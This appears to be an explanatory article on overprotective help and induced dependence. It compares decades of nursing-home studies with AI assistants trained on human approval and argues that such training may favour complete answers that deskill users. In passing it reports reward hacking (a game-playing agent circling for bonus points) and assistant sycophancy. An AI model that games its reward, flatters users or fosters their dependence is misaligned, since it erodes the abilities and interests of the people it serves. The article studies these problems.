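# Overprotective assistance and induced dependence in AI assistants

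## What is overprotective assistance, and why might it be an alignment failure?

Overprotective assistance is help that takes over something a person could do or learn to do, and so removes the chance to practise. Psychologists had described the pattern in nursing homes by 1980. AI researchers now ask whether AI assistants have a similar effect on their users, and whether developers' training methods make it more likely.

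Suppose a nursing-home resident can button her own cardigan, but it takes her ten minutes. A busy aide does it for her in one. The aide is kind, the resident gets to breakfast on time, and she may well be grateful. But this happens every morning, and after some months she can no longer manage the buttons. Such help is common. In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) found that support for dependence was the most common kind of staff behaviour they recorded. Residents may also be able to do more than they usually do. *Improving Morning Care Routines of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* found that even people with very severe dementia took a larger part in dressing themselves once staff drew out their skills.

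*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants to learn to program and repeatedly brings coding problems to a mentor, who walks through each solution. Eventually the mentor notices that the student is relying on this help instead of learning to code, and the two talk about practice. An AI assistant in the mentor's place might never have that conversation. It could answer the fortieth request as completely as the first, leaving the student with correct homework but still unable to write a program.

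### Dependence, lost skill and skill that never forms

Both the resident and the student end up with induced dependence, which is a need for help that the help itself created or sustained. A person with a broken leg depends on crutches, but this is not induced dependence because the crutches did not cause the injury. The distinction is harder to draw during recovery. Someone who has had a stroke may need a great deal of help in the first weeks, but if that help continues unchanged, it can sustain a need that would otherwise have shrunk. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, an article on the social side of ageing, describes care-home residents who do not need support at first, but in whom the assumptions and treatment of staff may create the need.

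The resident had a skill and lost it, which is deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) advise treating deskilling as a gradual, partial loss of skill as practice declines, and warn against looking for a point at which the skill is gone. The student's case is missed learning, because the help replaced the practice that would have built the skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), for example, participants who talked with an AI system about false news stories readily used its help in making their judgements but did not learn the strategies for spotting a false story by themselves. Missed learning is harder to notice than deskilling because the person never gets worse at anything. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a person with their own past performance, but to detect missed learning they need a comparison with people who learned without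 the help.

In both cases, the relevant measure is unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without help. Assisted work doesn't show this, because a page of working code reveals little about whether the person could have written it alone. The obvious way to find out is to remove the help and see how the person does, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiments.

Heavy use of an assistant is different from dependence on it. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using an outside tool to reduce mental effort. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the calculator as a mostly harmless example, because an adult who already understands arithmetic gains speed and loses little. Counting requests is a poor way to measure dependence. An engineer who consults an assistant a hundred times a day on matters they could handle alone is less dependent than a student who consults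 it once a week, for the one exercise that would have taught the lesson.

Some evidence suggests that the number of requests for help is the wrong thing to measure. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when requests cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Yet in the study's statistical model, skill growth was more closely tied to how much reasoning people kept doing themselves than to how often they asked. The AI was simulated and the study covered only short-term learning of one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about years of use. It does suggest that two people with identical usage logs can develop different abilities.

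### Reinforcement and approval training

Reinforcement is part of the reason helpers drift into helping too much in nursing homes, and perhaps in AI. In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, regardless of anyone's intentions or whether the consequence looks like a reward. If a child misbehaves more after each scolding, the scolding is reinforcing the misbehaviour, even if the parent meant to stop it. Barton and colleagues used the word in this sense when they inferred that staff reinforcement maintained residents' dependent behaviour. For example, when a resident waits and an aide does the task for them, the resident becomes a little more likely to wait the next day.

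Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, explains that in reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The method draws heavily on behaviourist psychology. Its well-known weakness is that the system learns to earn the reward, which may differ from the outcome its designer wanted. One researcher trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's own points. The boat left the course, found a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there collecting them. Christian compares such cases to one from family life. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and soon found her forcing water on the boy so that he would need her help more often.

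Most developers of chat assistants have used a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human judgements. Researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback; a plainer name is approval training. It goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant produces two responses to the same request.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one, usually straight away.
3. Developers collect a large number of these choices and use them to train a second system, the preference model, to predict which response people would pick.
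4. The assistant then writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The technique took its current form in 2017, when researchers at the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They couldn't write a formula for a good backflip or steer the robot through one, but a person could look at two clips and say which came closer. Christian reports that a few hundred such comparisons, made over about an hour, were enough to teach the robot. OpenAI then applied the method to text, asking paid workers which of two summaries or two answers they preferred.

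The mathematics is short, and it makes plain what the reward can respond to. In the usual formulation the preference model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a request $x$, and training fits the scores so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. The score depends only on the request and the response, so it doesn't account for what the user can do a week later.

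The person who judges a response also doesn't have to be the person who made the request. Christian likens the resulting response to the one a focus group would most approve of. A paid rater who sees a request for a sorting function often can't tell whether it came from a student preparing for an exam or an engineer with a deadline.

Approval training also differs from the arrangement in the Gans household. It usually scores one response at a time, so it does not reward an assistant for making the user need more help later. The worry about AI assistants is mainly that training may favour complete and immediate answers because people like them, and that users may lose skill as an unintended side effect.

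Developers now train assistants on tasks with checkable answers as well as on approval. Such a task might be a math problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The reward is for the correct result, so a response that left the last step to the user, as a good tutor might, would earn nothing.

Written principles are another source of training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a long statement of the values and conduct it intends for them. It uses the document directly in training, including to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is human agency, which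 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That comes close to a written rule against overprotective assistance. However, OpenAI conceded that its current models do not fully reflect the new text and that it is looking for new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

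### The alignment claim

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want or value. The argument that overprotective assistance is an alignment failure is that training rewarded the assistant for helping too much and never took into account the user's longer-term interest in staying capable. This could happen even if the assistant isn't malfunctioning and doesn't want to keep the user dependent.

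The phrase "never part of the reward" needs qualifying. A thoughtful rater may guess that a request comes from a learner and prefer a hint to a full solution, and the preference model will learn that preference. But the preference rests on a guess, and if the guess is wrong and the response that looked more educational taught nothing, no later measurement of the learner will correct it.

Liu and colleagues describe the loss of cognitive skill as an underappreciated example of a wider mismatch between what training rewards and what users need. They trace sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, to the same mismatch. But a sycophantic reply often has a fault that a careful reader can find, such as praise for a bad plan, while an overprotective reply can be accurate, courteous and exactly what the user asked for.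 If it does harm, the harm is to what the person can do some weeks later.

This may be one reason the subject has had so little technical attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling, compared with more than 2,000 papers on AI safety that year. A keyword search misses work that uses other vocabulary, so the true number on deskilling is probably not zero, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. One cause they suggest is that toxic language can be detected in a single sentence, whereas harm to cognition would have to be traced through a whole conversation or across many.

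A sceptic can fairly reply that there is no failure here at all. The student asked for the answer and got it. A calculator that multiplies correctly is not misaligned because its owner has forgotten the times tables. The trouble with this reply is that developers have set themselves a higher standard. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the Anthropic document, distinguish helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user, ask for weight on the user's long-term flourishing, and warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. By that standard an assistant could collect high ratings from a student for a year and still have failed. The sceptic is right about the engineer, however, who wanted a working function and has no use for the lesson. So the claim cannot cover all generous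 help. It holds only where three things are true:

- Too much help causes a loss of ability, through deskilling or missed learning.
- Approval favours that kind of help over help that would have kept the person capable.
- The people affected would object on reflection.

A correlation between help and weakness does not establish the causal condition, because weakness also attracts help. Frail residents get more assistance than sturdy ones, and struggling students have more reason to ask for answers. Good results while the help lasts do not refute the condition either. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate based on how assisted and independent work compare in the short run. In that model, AI assistance can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long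 run than it would have been without AI. This shows that early gains are compatible with long-run losses, but experiments are needed to measure how often real people follow such a path.

Early evidence supports the condition about approval but does not settle it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that exchanges with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings. However, disempowerment is a broader notion than lost skill, and a high rating is only an input to training. The condition could still fail even if the harm were real. If raters reliably preferred a good hint to a finished solution, approval training would protect people's skills. Any loss of skill would then have another cause, perhaps training with checkable answers or what users ask for, and changing how raters judge would do little to prevent it.

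Overprotective assistance is an alignment failure only if the person would object to it on reflection, so the claim does not condemn every labour-saving device. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as that of someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want to learn how to write it. If the same person has said that they want to improve, that reliance is no longer acceptable, even though the request and the code may be identical. Christian favours independence more strongly, holding that true care includes empowering people to no longer need it, but a resident who would rather spend ten minutes at breakfast than on buttoning her clothes has a reasonable case against him. Her preference carries most weight if she knows what she is giving up, and overprotective help can take away that knowledge too. Liu and colleagues suggest that people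 with no chance to work alone never find out what they are capable of.

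## What did observers see caregivers do?

Margret Baltes, a psychologist at the Free University of Berlin, spent about twenty years studying how older people come to depend on others. *The many faces of dependency in old age* (Baltes, 1996) describes the whole research programme. Much of the research was observational. Observers went into nursing homes during morning care, when residents wash and dress, and recorded in order what each resident did and what the staff member did next.

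The order of events mattered because the theory was about the consequences of residents' behaviour. Earlier research had shown that residents behaved more or less dependently according to what followed their behaviour. It was not yet known whether staff were unintentionally supplying such consequences during routine care.

The observers classified a resident's behavior as independent when, for example, she picked up her own hairbrush, and as dependent when she held out her arms and waited to be dressed. They classified a staff response as dependence-supportive if it took over a task or rewarded the resident for not doing it, as when an aide took the hairbrush out of her hand. An independence-supportive response prompted or praised the resident's own effort, or left room for it. These categories describe what people did but leave out an important fact, which is what the resident was capable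 of doing.

### Two studies from 1980

Barton and colleagues observed 17 staff members and 36 residents during morning care every day for 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents averaged only about 16 acts each, so the results are better evidence of the general habits of care than of any one person's behavior.

Residents behaved independently more often than they did anything else. When a resident behaved dependently, staff most often supported that dependence. But staff also responded to independent acts by supporting dependence more often than by supporting independence. For example, if a resident began to wash her own face, an aide was more likely to finish the job for her than to encourage her to continue.

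Independent behaviour was still the most common thing residents did, even though staff did so little to encourage it. Barton and colleagues concluded that staff were not sustaining it. They suggested that residents might find independent acts rewarding in themselves, or that people other than staff encouraged them. They applied their reinforcement explanation only to dependent behaviour.

The other 1980 study, *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980), looked at a single ward. Four observers watched six staff members and the 48 residents in their care for an hour each morning over 11 days. Agreement between observers, checked in eight sessions, ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 and averaged 0.946, where 1.00 is perfect agreement. Careless coding is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though good agreement only shows that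 the observers applied the definitions in the same way.

Here too, residents behaved independently more often than dependently. Staff almost always supported dependent behaviour, but usually did not respond when residents did something for themselves. Overall, staff most often gave no response. Dependence-supportive behaviour was the next most common, and independence-supportive behaviour was the rarest.

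The two studies give different pictures of what happened after a resident acted independently. Interference stands out in Barton and colleagues' data, and silence in the data from the single ward. The findings are compatible, since an aide could ignore most independent acts and still, when she did respond, take over more often than she gave praise. Which picture is closer to the truth matters because taking over deprives the resident of practice, whereas silence lets the resident carry on.

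Silence is also ambiguous. An aide who deliberately stands back while a resident fumbles with a button is giving her room to try, as a good helper might, but to an observer the aide may look just like one who hasn't noticed. Baltes and colleagues interpreted the sequences in terms of reinforcement, and on that reading an act that gets no response loses reinforcement. But a resident who takes pride in dressing herself might not need a response to keep doing it.

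### Sequences and chance

Sequential analysis can show whether staff help depends on what the resident has just done. It compares how often a response follows a particular act with how often that response occurs overall. A count of how often staff help cannot show this, because an aide who helps all morning regardless of what the resident does will often help after both dependent and independent acts.

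The following numbers are invented. Suppose observers on a ward record 300 staff responses, counting "no response" as one of the possibilities.

| What the resident did | Dependence-supportive response | Independence-supportive response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent act | 60 | 3 | 37 | 100 |
| Independent act | 30 | 12 | 158 | 200 |
| All acts | 90 | 15 | 195 | 300 |

Overall, 90 of the 300 responses are dependence-supportive, or 30%. If staff paid no attention to what residents did, about 30 of the 100 responses to dependent acts should be of this kind. The observers counted 60. To judge whether the excess could be luck, divide it by the amount that such a count typically varies by chance:

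$$z = \frac{60 - 30}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}} \approx 6.5$$

The denominator is about 4.6, so the count is 6.5 standard deviations above what chance predicts. Researchers commonly treat anything beyond about 2 as unlikely to be luck, so dependent behaviour reliably brings help on this ward.

In the row for independent acts, staff took over 30 times and encouraged the resident only 12 times, the kind of imbalance Barton and colleagues reported. Yet we would expect 60 take-overs among 200 responses by chance, so staff were less likely than usual to take over after an independent act ($z \approx -4.6$). Encouragement was barely more common than its general rate of 5% (12 against an expected 10, $z \approx 0.6$). Staff on such a ward mostly let independent acts pass, rather than punishing them or taking over whenever they see them, and encouragement is so rare that even a modest number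 of take-overs exceeds it.

The formula understates the uncertainty on real wards because it treats every response as independent. A hurried aide will take over ten tasks in a row, and the same resident may appear in the data dozens of times. With only six staff members on one ward, a couple of unusually brisk aides could shift the whole result.

### The dependency-support script

*On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents* (1983), a replication three years later, made the results from the single ward look less like a fluke. Researchers observed 40 residents for three 14-day periods, three months apart. They also looked beyond self-care, recording whether residents were constructively engaged (chatting with a neighbour, for example), obstructively engaged, or not engaged in anything.

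In these homes, residents could dependably get a response from someone only by needing help with self-care. Support followed dependent self-care so regularly that the researchers called it continuous. They found no particular response that dependably followed when residents cared for themselves independently, were obstructive, or did nothing. Constructive engagement sometimes brought supportive responses.

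The programme calls this pattern the dependency-support script, meaning a routine in which each party knows its part. The resident waits or asks, and the helper steps in. Its counterpart is the independence-ignore script, in which the resident manages alone and nobody responds. eCampusOntario's open textbook *Living arrangements* describes the two together as a pattern in which helpers attend to dependent behaviour at once and at best ignore independent behaviour. It adds that well-meaning carers can fall into this pattern.

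Baltes and Wahl (1992), in *The dependency-support script in institutions*, asked whether the script extended to older people living in the community. Across the programme's studies, it appeared in private homes as well as institutions, and among family members as well as staff, so institutional routines such as rotas and fixed breakfast times can't be the whole explanation.

More recent observers have used different categories, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *THE SUPPORT OF AUTONOMY FOR NURSING HOME RESIDENTS WITH DEMENTIA*, made 1,815 structured observations of 55 residents on eight Dutch wards, covering getting up, physical care, appearance and breakfast. Staff controlled residents' choices in almost all of these areas and took over tasks whether or not the resident was capable of choosing. This is close to what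 the earlier observers saw, but residents who can make a choice can't always carry it out themselves. For example, a resident may be able to decide which shirt to wear but need help putting it on.

Other results are less bleak. For *Need support and wellbeing during morning care activities*, Custers, Kuin and colleagues (2011) filmed residents of four Dutch nursing homes, each on three mornings with different caregivers. They rated how well the caregivers supported the residents' needs for relatedness, autonomy and competence, and the average rating was moderate. More highly educated caregivers gave more of this support. In *Nurses’ scope of practice and fundamental care in relation to older people* (2026), which covers care at home, older people had some input or took some part in 87% of observations, and nursing staff acted without any input from them in 18%. The figures total more than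 100%, so a single observation could evidently include both. "Some input" could include lifting an arm while a nurse does the rest. Even so, the 87% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that carers of older people routinely do everything for them.

### Why staff take over

These observers could not see why staff acted as they did. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 nursing assistants from five nursing homes in Hunan Province, China, about their reasons. Most had never heard the term "independence-supportive care", and one wondered whether it meant volunteering, but several practised it anyway. One let disabled residents try using a spoon themselves first and fed them only if they couldn't manage.

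The most common complaint was lack of time. Staff can bathe a resident faster than she can bathe herself, and if she does it herself, someone has to stay nearby to keep her safe. One assistant said looking after seven or eight residents was already exhausting. Another, who had six, could help each of them practise walking once a week at most. In *Promoting the Physical Activity of Older Adults in Institutional Long‐Term Care* (2025), a nurse likewise says that residents do things independently if staff give them time, and colleagues admit that when rushed, they promote independence less than they could.

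*The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes nursing home staff who spoon-fed a resident they knew could feed herself, because they were short of time. Janet Gelein, a researcher and nurse practitioner, was spoon-feeding a resident named Emily in a well-regarded American nursing home and began to wonder whether Emily needed it. She closed Emily's hand around the spoon and guided it several times, praised her, and then moved the pudding in front of her. Emily hesitated, then ate the whole dish by herself. When Gelein told the staff and managers, they replied, "yes, we know, but we don't have time." They had dozens of residents to feed before the meal ended.

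*What do we know about nursing practice in relation to functional ability* (2025) describes a case in which short-staffed nurses put continent residents in diapers, although the nurses knew this contradicted what they called best practice. Some residents struggled hard every day to take part in their own care, and even staff who worked closely with them could be unaware of it.

The aide who saves nine minutes today by dressing a resident may not be the one who does the extra work later if the resident forgets how to dress and needs help every morning. According to *Dignity of Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), a systematic review of interviews and similar evidence, high staff turnover means that residents rarely have the same carer consistently. A new carer also has no way of knowing what the resident could do months earlier.

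Fear of blame has the same effect. The assistants in Hunan worried about falls and choking, and about the complaints from families, criticism from managers and docked pay that could follow. One said she preferred bedridden residents because at least they couldn't fall. Her preference is disheartening but understandable, since a fall can be blamed on whoever was on shift, while a slow loss of leg strength is hard to blame on anyone. The assistants' training covered a great deal about preventing falls and moving people safely, but little about improving what residents could do. Most assistants still allowed independent activity when they could supervise closely and the task seemed manageable.

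Some staff don't expect residents to be capable. One assistant reasoned that if residents could look after themselves, their families wouldn't have sent them there. Others went by the care level on the assessment form, which grades a person's overall need and may not show whether she can hold a toothbrush. *Care for older adults with disabilities in Long Term Care Facility* (2023), based on 14 interviews, found that staff tended to confuse independence with mental clarity. One staff member described it as a habit to help people who couldn't answer for themselves, and thought that a person in a wheelchair had to have help.

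Older people can come to share such expectations. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* recounts Vern Bengtson's "cycle of induced incompetence", in which people assume that the old are in decline, read ordinary lapses as proof, and convey that judgement to the older person, who may accept it and stop using abilities they still have. Samuel Johnson noticed the last step in the eighteenth century, when he observed that an old man who mislays his hat says he must be getting old, while a young man says only that he has mislaid it.

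Low expectations don't fully explain how caregivers behaved. Custers and colleagues found that caregivers gave more support for autonomy, competence and relatedness to residents with stronger impairments, whereas prejudice alone would more likely have led to the opposite result. Their measure combines several needs, so this doesn't show that frailer residents got more chances to do things for themselves.

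Families and residents can also ask for too much help. Some relatives in Hunan judged the quality of care by how many tasks staff completed, and one care assistant said families usually want staff to do more so that the resident can do less. Residents who could feed themselves saw others being fed and wanted the same because they had paid for it. A care assistant who held back to preserve a resident's abilities could seem to be neglecting her job.

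Pressure from relatives is the closest of these to approval training, because a relative judges the care without receiving it and can most easily see how much the helper did. The other pressures carry over less well to AI. Writing out a full solution doesn't save an assistant time, since a hint would usually be shorter, and any time pressure comes from the user. The assistant also has no pay to lose if a user is harmed, although the company that runs it may well worry about blame.

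Some caregivers avoid taking over, even under pressure. Nursing-home staff interviewed for *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes* (2024) described gently nudging residents to try tasks and praising them when they completed one, particularly one they had lacked confidence in. In *Family carers and the provision of person-centred dementia care for activities of daily living* (2025), some people caring for a partner with dementia put medication where their partner would notice it instead of telling them to take it. Some preferred to talk their partner through a task because physical help left less for the partner to do.

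These are accounts of what people say they do, and practice can differ, as it did for the nurses who used diapers against their own advice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewer's background in long-term care might have encouraged flattering answers. Their participants also volunteered after hearing about the study from their managers. Their candour about docked pay and bedridden residents suggests that at least some of them weren't trying to impress anyone. But nobody observed these assistants at work to see how often time or fear determined what they did.

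### Limits of observation

The observational studies show fairly convincingly that help reliably followed dependent behaviour in the homes they covered, but they do not establish whether the help caused the dependence. To call the help reinforcement, researchers would have to see not only an aide stepping in whenever a resident waits, but also the resident waiting more often because of it. When Barton and colleagues wrote that staff reinforcement maintained dependent behaviour, they were combining the sequences they observed with earlier evidence that such behaviour responds to its consequences. Their inference is reasonable, but the sequences alone would look much the same if residents waited because they were too weak to start and staff were responding sensibly.

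In the 1983 replication, the patterns were similar for residents in better and worse health, which is some evidence against the idea that the script merely reflects who is ill. It isn't decisive, because general health is only a rough guide to whether someone can manage a particular task. A resident with a heart condition, for example, may still be able to fasten a button.

In the same study, residents' behaviour was highly stable across the three occasions, and the patterns were similar however long people had lived there. If the script steadily wore residents down, they should have become more dependent as the months passed, and long-term residents should have looked worse than newcomers. The script could still have done harm. The damage might happen soon after admission and then level off, or roughly six months might be too short to see it. The frailest long-term residents may also have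 died, leaving a hardier group behind. But these observations don't show the feedback loop of ever-increasing dependency that eCampusOntario warns about.

They don't show a loss of ability either. An observer who sees an aide dress a resident cannot tell whether the resident has forgotten how, never got the chance that morning, or would rather not. Only the first is deskilling. To find out, someone has to offer the resident the chance and see what happens, as Gelein did with the spoon. Without that step, researchers can't say which of the dependence-supportive responses were overprotective, since taking over a task that a person cannot do is just care. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* goes further than the evidence allows when it cites Baltes and Wahl as support for the claim that staff can create needs residents did not have. That may well be true, but showing it takes controlled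 trials in which researchers vary the help or retrain the staff.

A resident might also have her own reasons for waiting for help. In the homes studied in 1983, needing help brought someone to residents, while managing alone brought no dependable response. Baltes came to think that dependence could serve the dependent person. Someone who spends most of the day alone may value ten minutes of company more than doing up her own buttons.

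## Does too much help cause the loss, and can it be reversed?

To test whether help causes dependence, researchers have to decide who gets help. If they assign it at random, frail people are equally likely to land in either group, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to arise only because frail people get more help. Jerry Avorn, a physician, and Ellen Langer, a psychologist, ran such an experiment in 1982.

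### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

Avorn and Langer tested 72 nursing-home residents on a simple jigsaw puzzle and then randomly divided them into three groups. Over four sessions, one group received extensive help with the puzzle and another received only encouragement. The third had no contact with the researchers between the first and final tests. At the final test, the residents who had received help did worse than they had at the start, while those who had received only encouragement did better.

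The helped residents' performance fell, so they lost something they had at the beginning rather than just missing a chance to learn. The help probably changed how they approached the puzzle, not their ability to fit pieces together, because four sessions are very little time for a skill to fade. A resident who has watched someone else place the pieces may conclude that the task is too hard for her, or she may wait for the helper to place the next one. In either case, a few words of encouragement might bring her score back up.

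Both the helped and the encouraged residents had company during the sessions, so company alone can't explain the difference. But each group had only about two dozen people, and doing a jigsaw is very different from years of washing and dressing. The experiment shows that help can lower unassisted performance in the short run, but not how much of a long-term resident's dependence began that way.

### Choice, responsibility and a plant

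Langer and another psychologist, Judith Rodin, had already worked on a broader version of the idea. They suspected that nursing-home residents were debilitated partly because they lived in "a virtually decision-free environment", as they put it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). If so, some of the damage might be reversible.

The experiment took place in a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator held a meeting on each of two floors, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. On the fourth floor, she stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, and residents could make choices and had a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and staff made the decisions and looked after the plants.

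Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents had improved more in alertness, active participation and general well-being. Their average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while the other floor's fell from 5.99 to 5.84. These changes are small, and they come from 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%.

Much of the study's fame comes from its follow-up. Eighteen months later, the residents given more responsibility still had better nurses' ratings and health measures, and fewer of them had died. Green (2014), a psychologist writing to an email list for psychology teachers, reported that 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group (15%) and 13 of 44 in the comparison group (30%) had died. The original article gave the difference a z-score of 3.14, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A published correction reduced the score to 1.74, which means that if the treatment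 had no effect on deaths, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08).

As quoted in the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the correction described the result as "only marginally significant" and in need of more cautious interpretation. Few people noticed the correction, which had six citations in other scholarly work, compared with 848 for the plant study, according to the same article.

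The correction also left a more basic problem in place. The researchers had assigned whole floors to the treatments, and people on one floor share nurses, routines and infections. Their outcomes therefore tend to be alike for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of people on each floor and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is only 0.02 and each floor has about 45 people, the design effect is roughly 1.9 and the z-score falls from 1.74 to about 1.3. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. We can't estimate $\rho$ from this study because each treatment was given to only one floor, so the effect of the treatment can't be separated from other differences between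 the floors.

The clinical psychologist James Coyne thinks any effect on deaths in such a small study is probably spurious. He says the study would not meet today's standards of rigour, though neither would much other work from the 1970s, including some of his own. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That conclusion is too strong, because the data can neither confirm a benefit nor rule one out. From Green's figures, the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the comparison group, but the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds to odds almost seven times as high.

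Stuart McKelvie, a psychologist, defended the studies in the same email discussion after rereading both papers. He found no serious errors in the methods as reported, and noted that the raters did not know which treatment residents had received. He also pointed out that the death rates had surprised the original researchers. Blind rating makes the early improvements in alertness and activity more believable, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing only two floors.

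Even if the improvements were real, they would not show that too much help had caused the earlier decline. The residents got a speech, some choices and a plant all at once, and the researchers did not vary how much help anyone received with a particular task. Residents may also have benefited from moving more to look after the plant.

### Excess disability

Excess disability is disability beyond what a person's impairment can explain. For example, a resident with dementia may be unable to plan the steps of getting dressed but still able to put an arm in a sleeve when someone holds out the shirt and asks her to. If staff dress her completely, she appears more disabled than her illness makes her.

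Joan Rogers and colleagues tested whether nursing-home residents with dementia could do more for themselves than they did under usual care. For 17 residents, they compared usual morning care with rehabilitative care, in which the helper tries to draw out whatever the resident can still do. The residents did more for themselves under rehabilitative care, which showed, as Janet Gelein had with Emily's spoon, that they could do some of the tasks staff were taking over.

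Seventeen people are too few for a reliable estimate of how common or how large the gap is. Rehabilitative care may also bring more time and attention, and a resident might respond to those as much as to the chance to act. Still, dementia is progressive, so a resident is unlikely to relearn how to dress in a short period. If she suddenly does more of it herself, she probably had the ability all along but had no opportunity to use it under usual care.

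### Training the staff

If staff habits create excess disability, changing those habits should reduce it. Margret Baltes, who had spent years observing how staff responded to residents, tested this with Eva-Maria Neumann and Susanne Zank in 1994. They trained nursing-home staff to support independence and compared them with a control group. The trained staff supported independent behaviour more, and residents behaved independently more often.

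This is better evidence than the earlier observations, because the researchers changed the staff's behaviour first and the residents' behaviour changed afterwards. But they measured what residents did during care. If an aide stops taking the hairbrush away, the resident will brush her own hair more often even if her ability hasn't changed. The extra activity is worth having for its own sake, but evidence from the larger trials is less encouraging about whether it also builds or preserves ability.

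*Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls* (Kerse, Peri and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 682 residents of 41 homes in New Zealand. The researchers randomised whole homes, as Langer and Rodin had randomised floors, but each group had enough homes for differences between homes to roughly even out. The residents needed help with at least two everyday activities, though most could feed themselves and walk to some degree.

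In 21 of the homes, a specialist nurse helped each resident choose a personally meaningful goal that would require more physical activity. She then identified the movements needed and built them into the resident's day. For example, someone who had trouble getting out of a chair might start by standing up and sitting down five times, twice a day. The usual care assistants were to supervise these movements. Residents in the other 20 homes received two social visits, to control for the effect of a visitor's attention.

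Over a year, the programme had no overall effect on function, quality of life or falls. Among residents with normal cognition, those in the programme declined a little less on a questionnaire about everyday function. The programme did not help residents with impaired cognition and may have harmed them.

| Residents | Group | Function score, start and 12 months (higher is better) | Share with depressive symptoms, start and 12 months |
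|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | Activity programme | 44.5, 43.6 | 37.1%, 37.9% |
| Normal cognition | Social visits | 44.9, 43.0 | 44.5%, 49.0% |
| Impaired cognition | Activity programme | 46.7, 42.5 | 41.9%, 63.8% |
| Impaired cognition | Social visits | 47.1, 46.8 | 38.4%, 35.9% |

The possible benefit in the first two rows is about one point over the year, on a scale where residents typically differed from one another by ten. Kerse and colleagues doubted that it mattered clinically, and since they examined many outcomes, one or two small differences could easily arise by chance. The rise in depression is harder to dismiss because it is large and the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.004. It still needs confirmation, since it was a secondary outcome in a subgroup. The researchers suggested that goal-setting may require normal cognition because the person has to see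 the goal as their own. A resident who keeps forgetting why she is practising, or who is repeatedly urged to do something she finds difficult, could well become discouraged.

Participation in the programme was low and uneven. Nurses reported that 44% of residents in the activity group did few or no sessions, and staff filled in their activity checklists less than half the time. Some homes took up the programme enthusiastically, while others barely did. But residents who followed it more closely did not improve more, and neither did those who reached their goals. This counts against the idea that better attendance alone would have prevented the programme's failure, though it isn't conclusive because the records of who did what were poor.

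The programme also did not directly test the removal of unnecessary help. Care assistants supervised extra exercises, but they could have kept buttoning residents' cardigans as before. In an earlier, smaller trial, a similar programme improved residents' quality of life, and more intensive exercise has improved mobility in other trials. The New Zealand result is therefore a reason for caution about light exercise delivered by busy staff, but only indirect evidence about overprotective care.

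### The Dutch SELF-program

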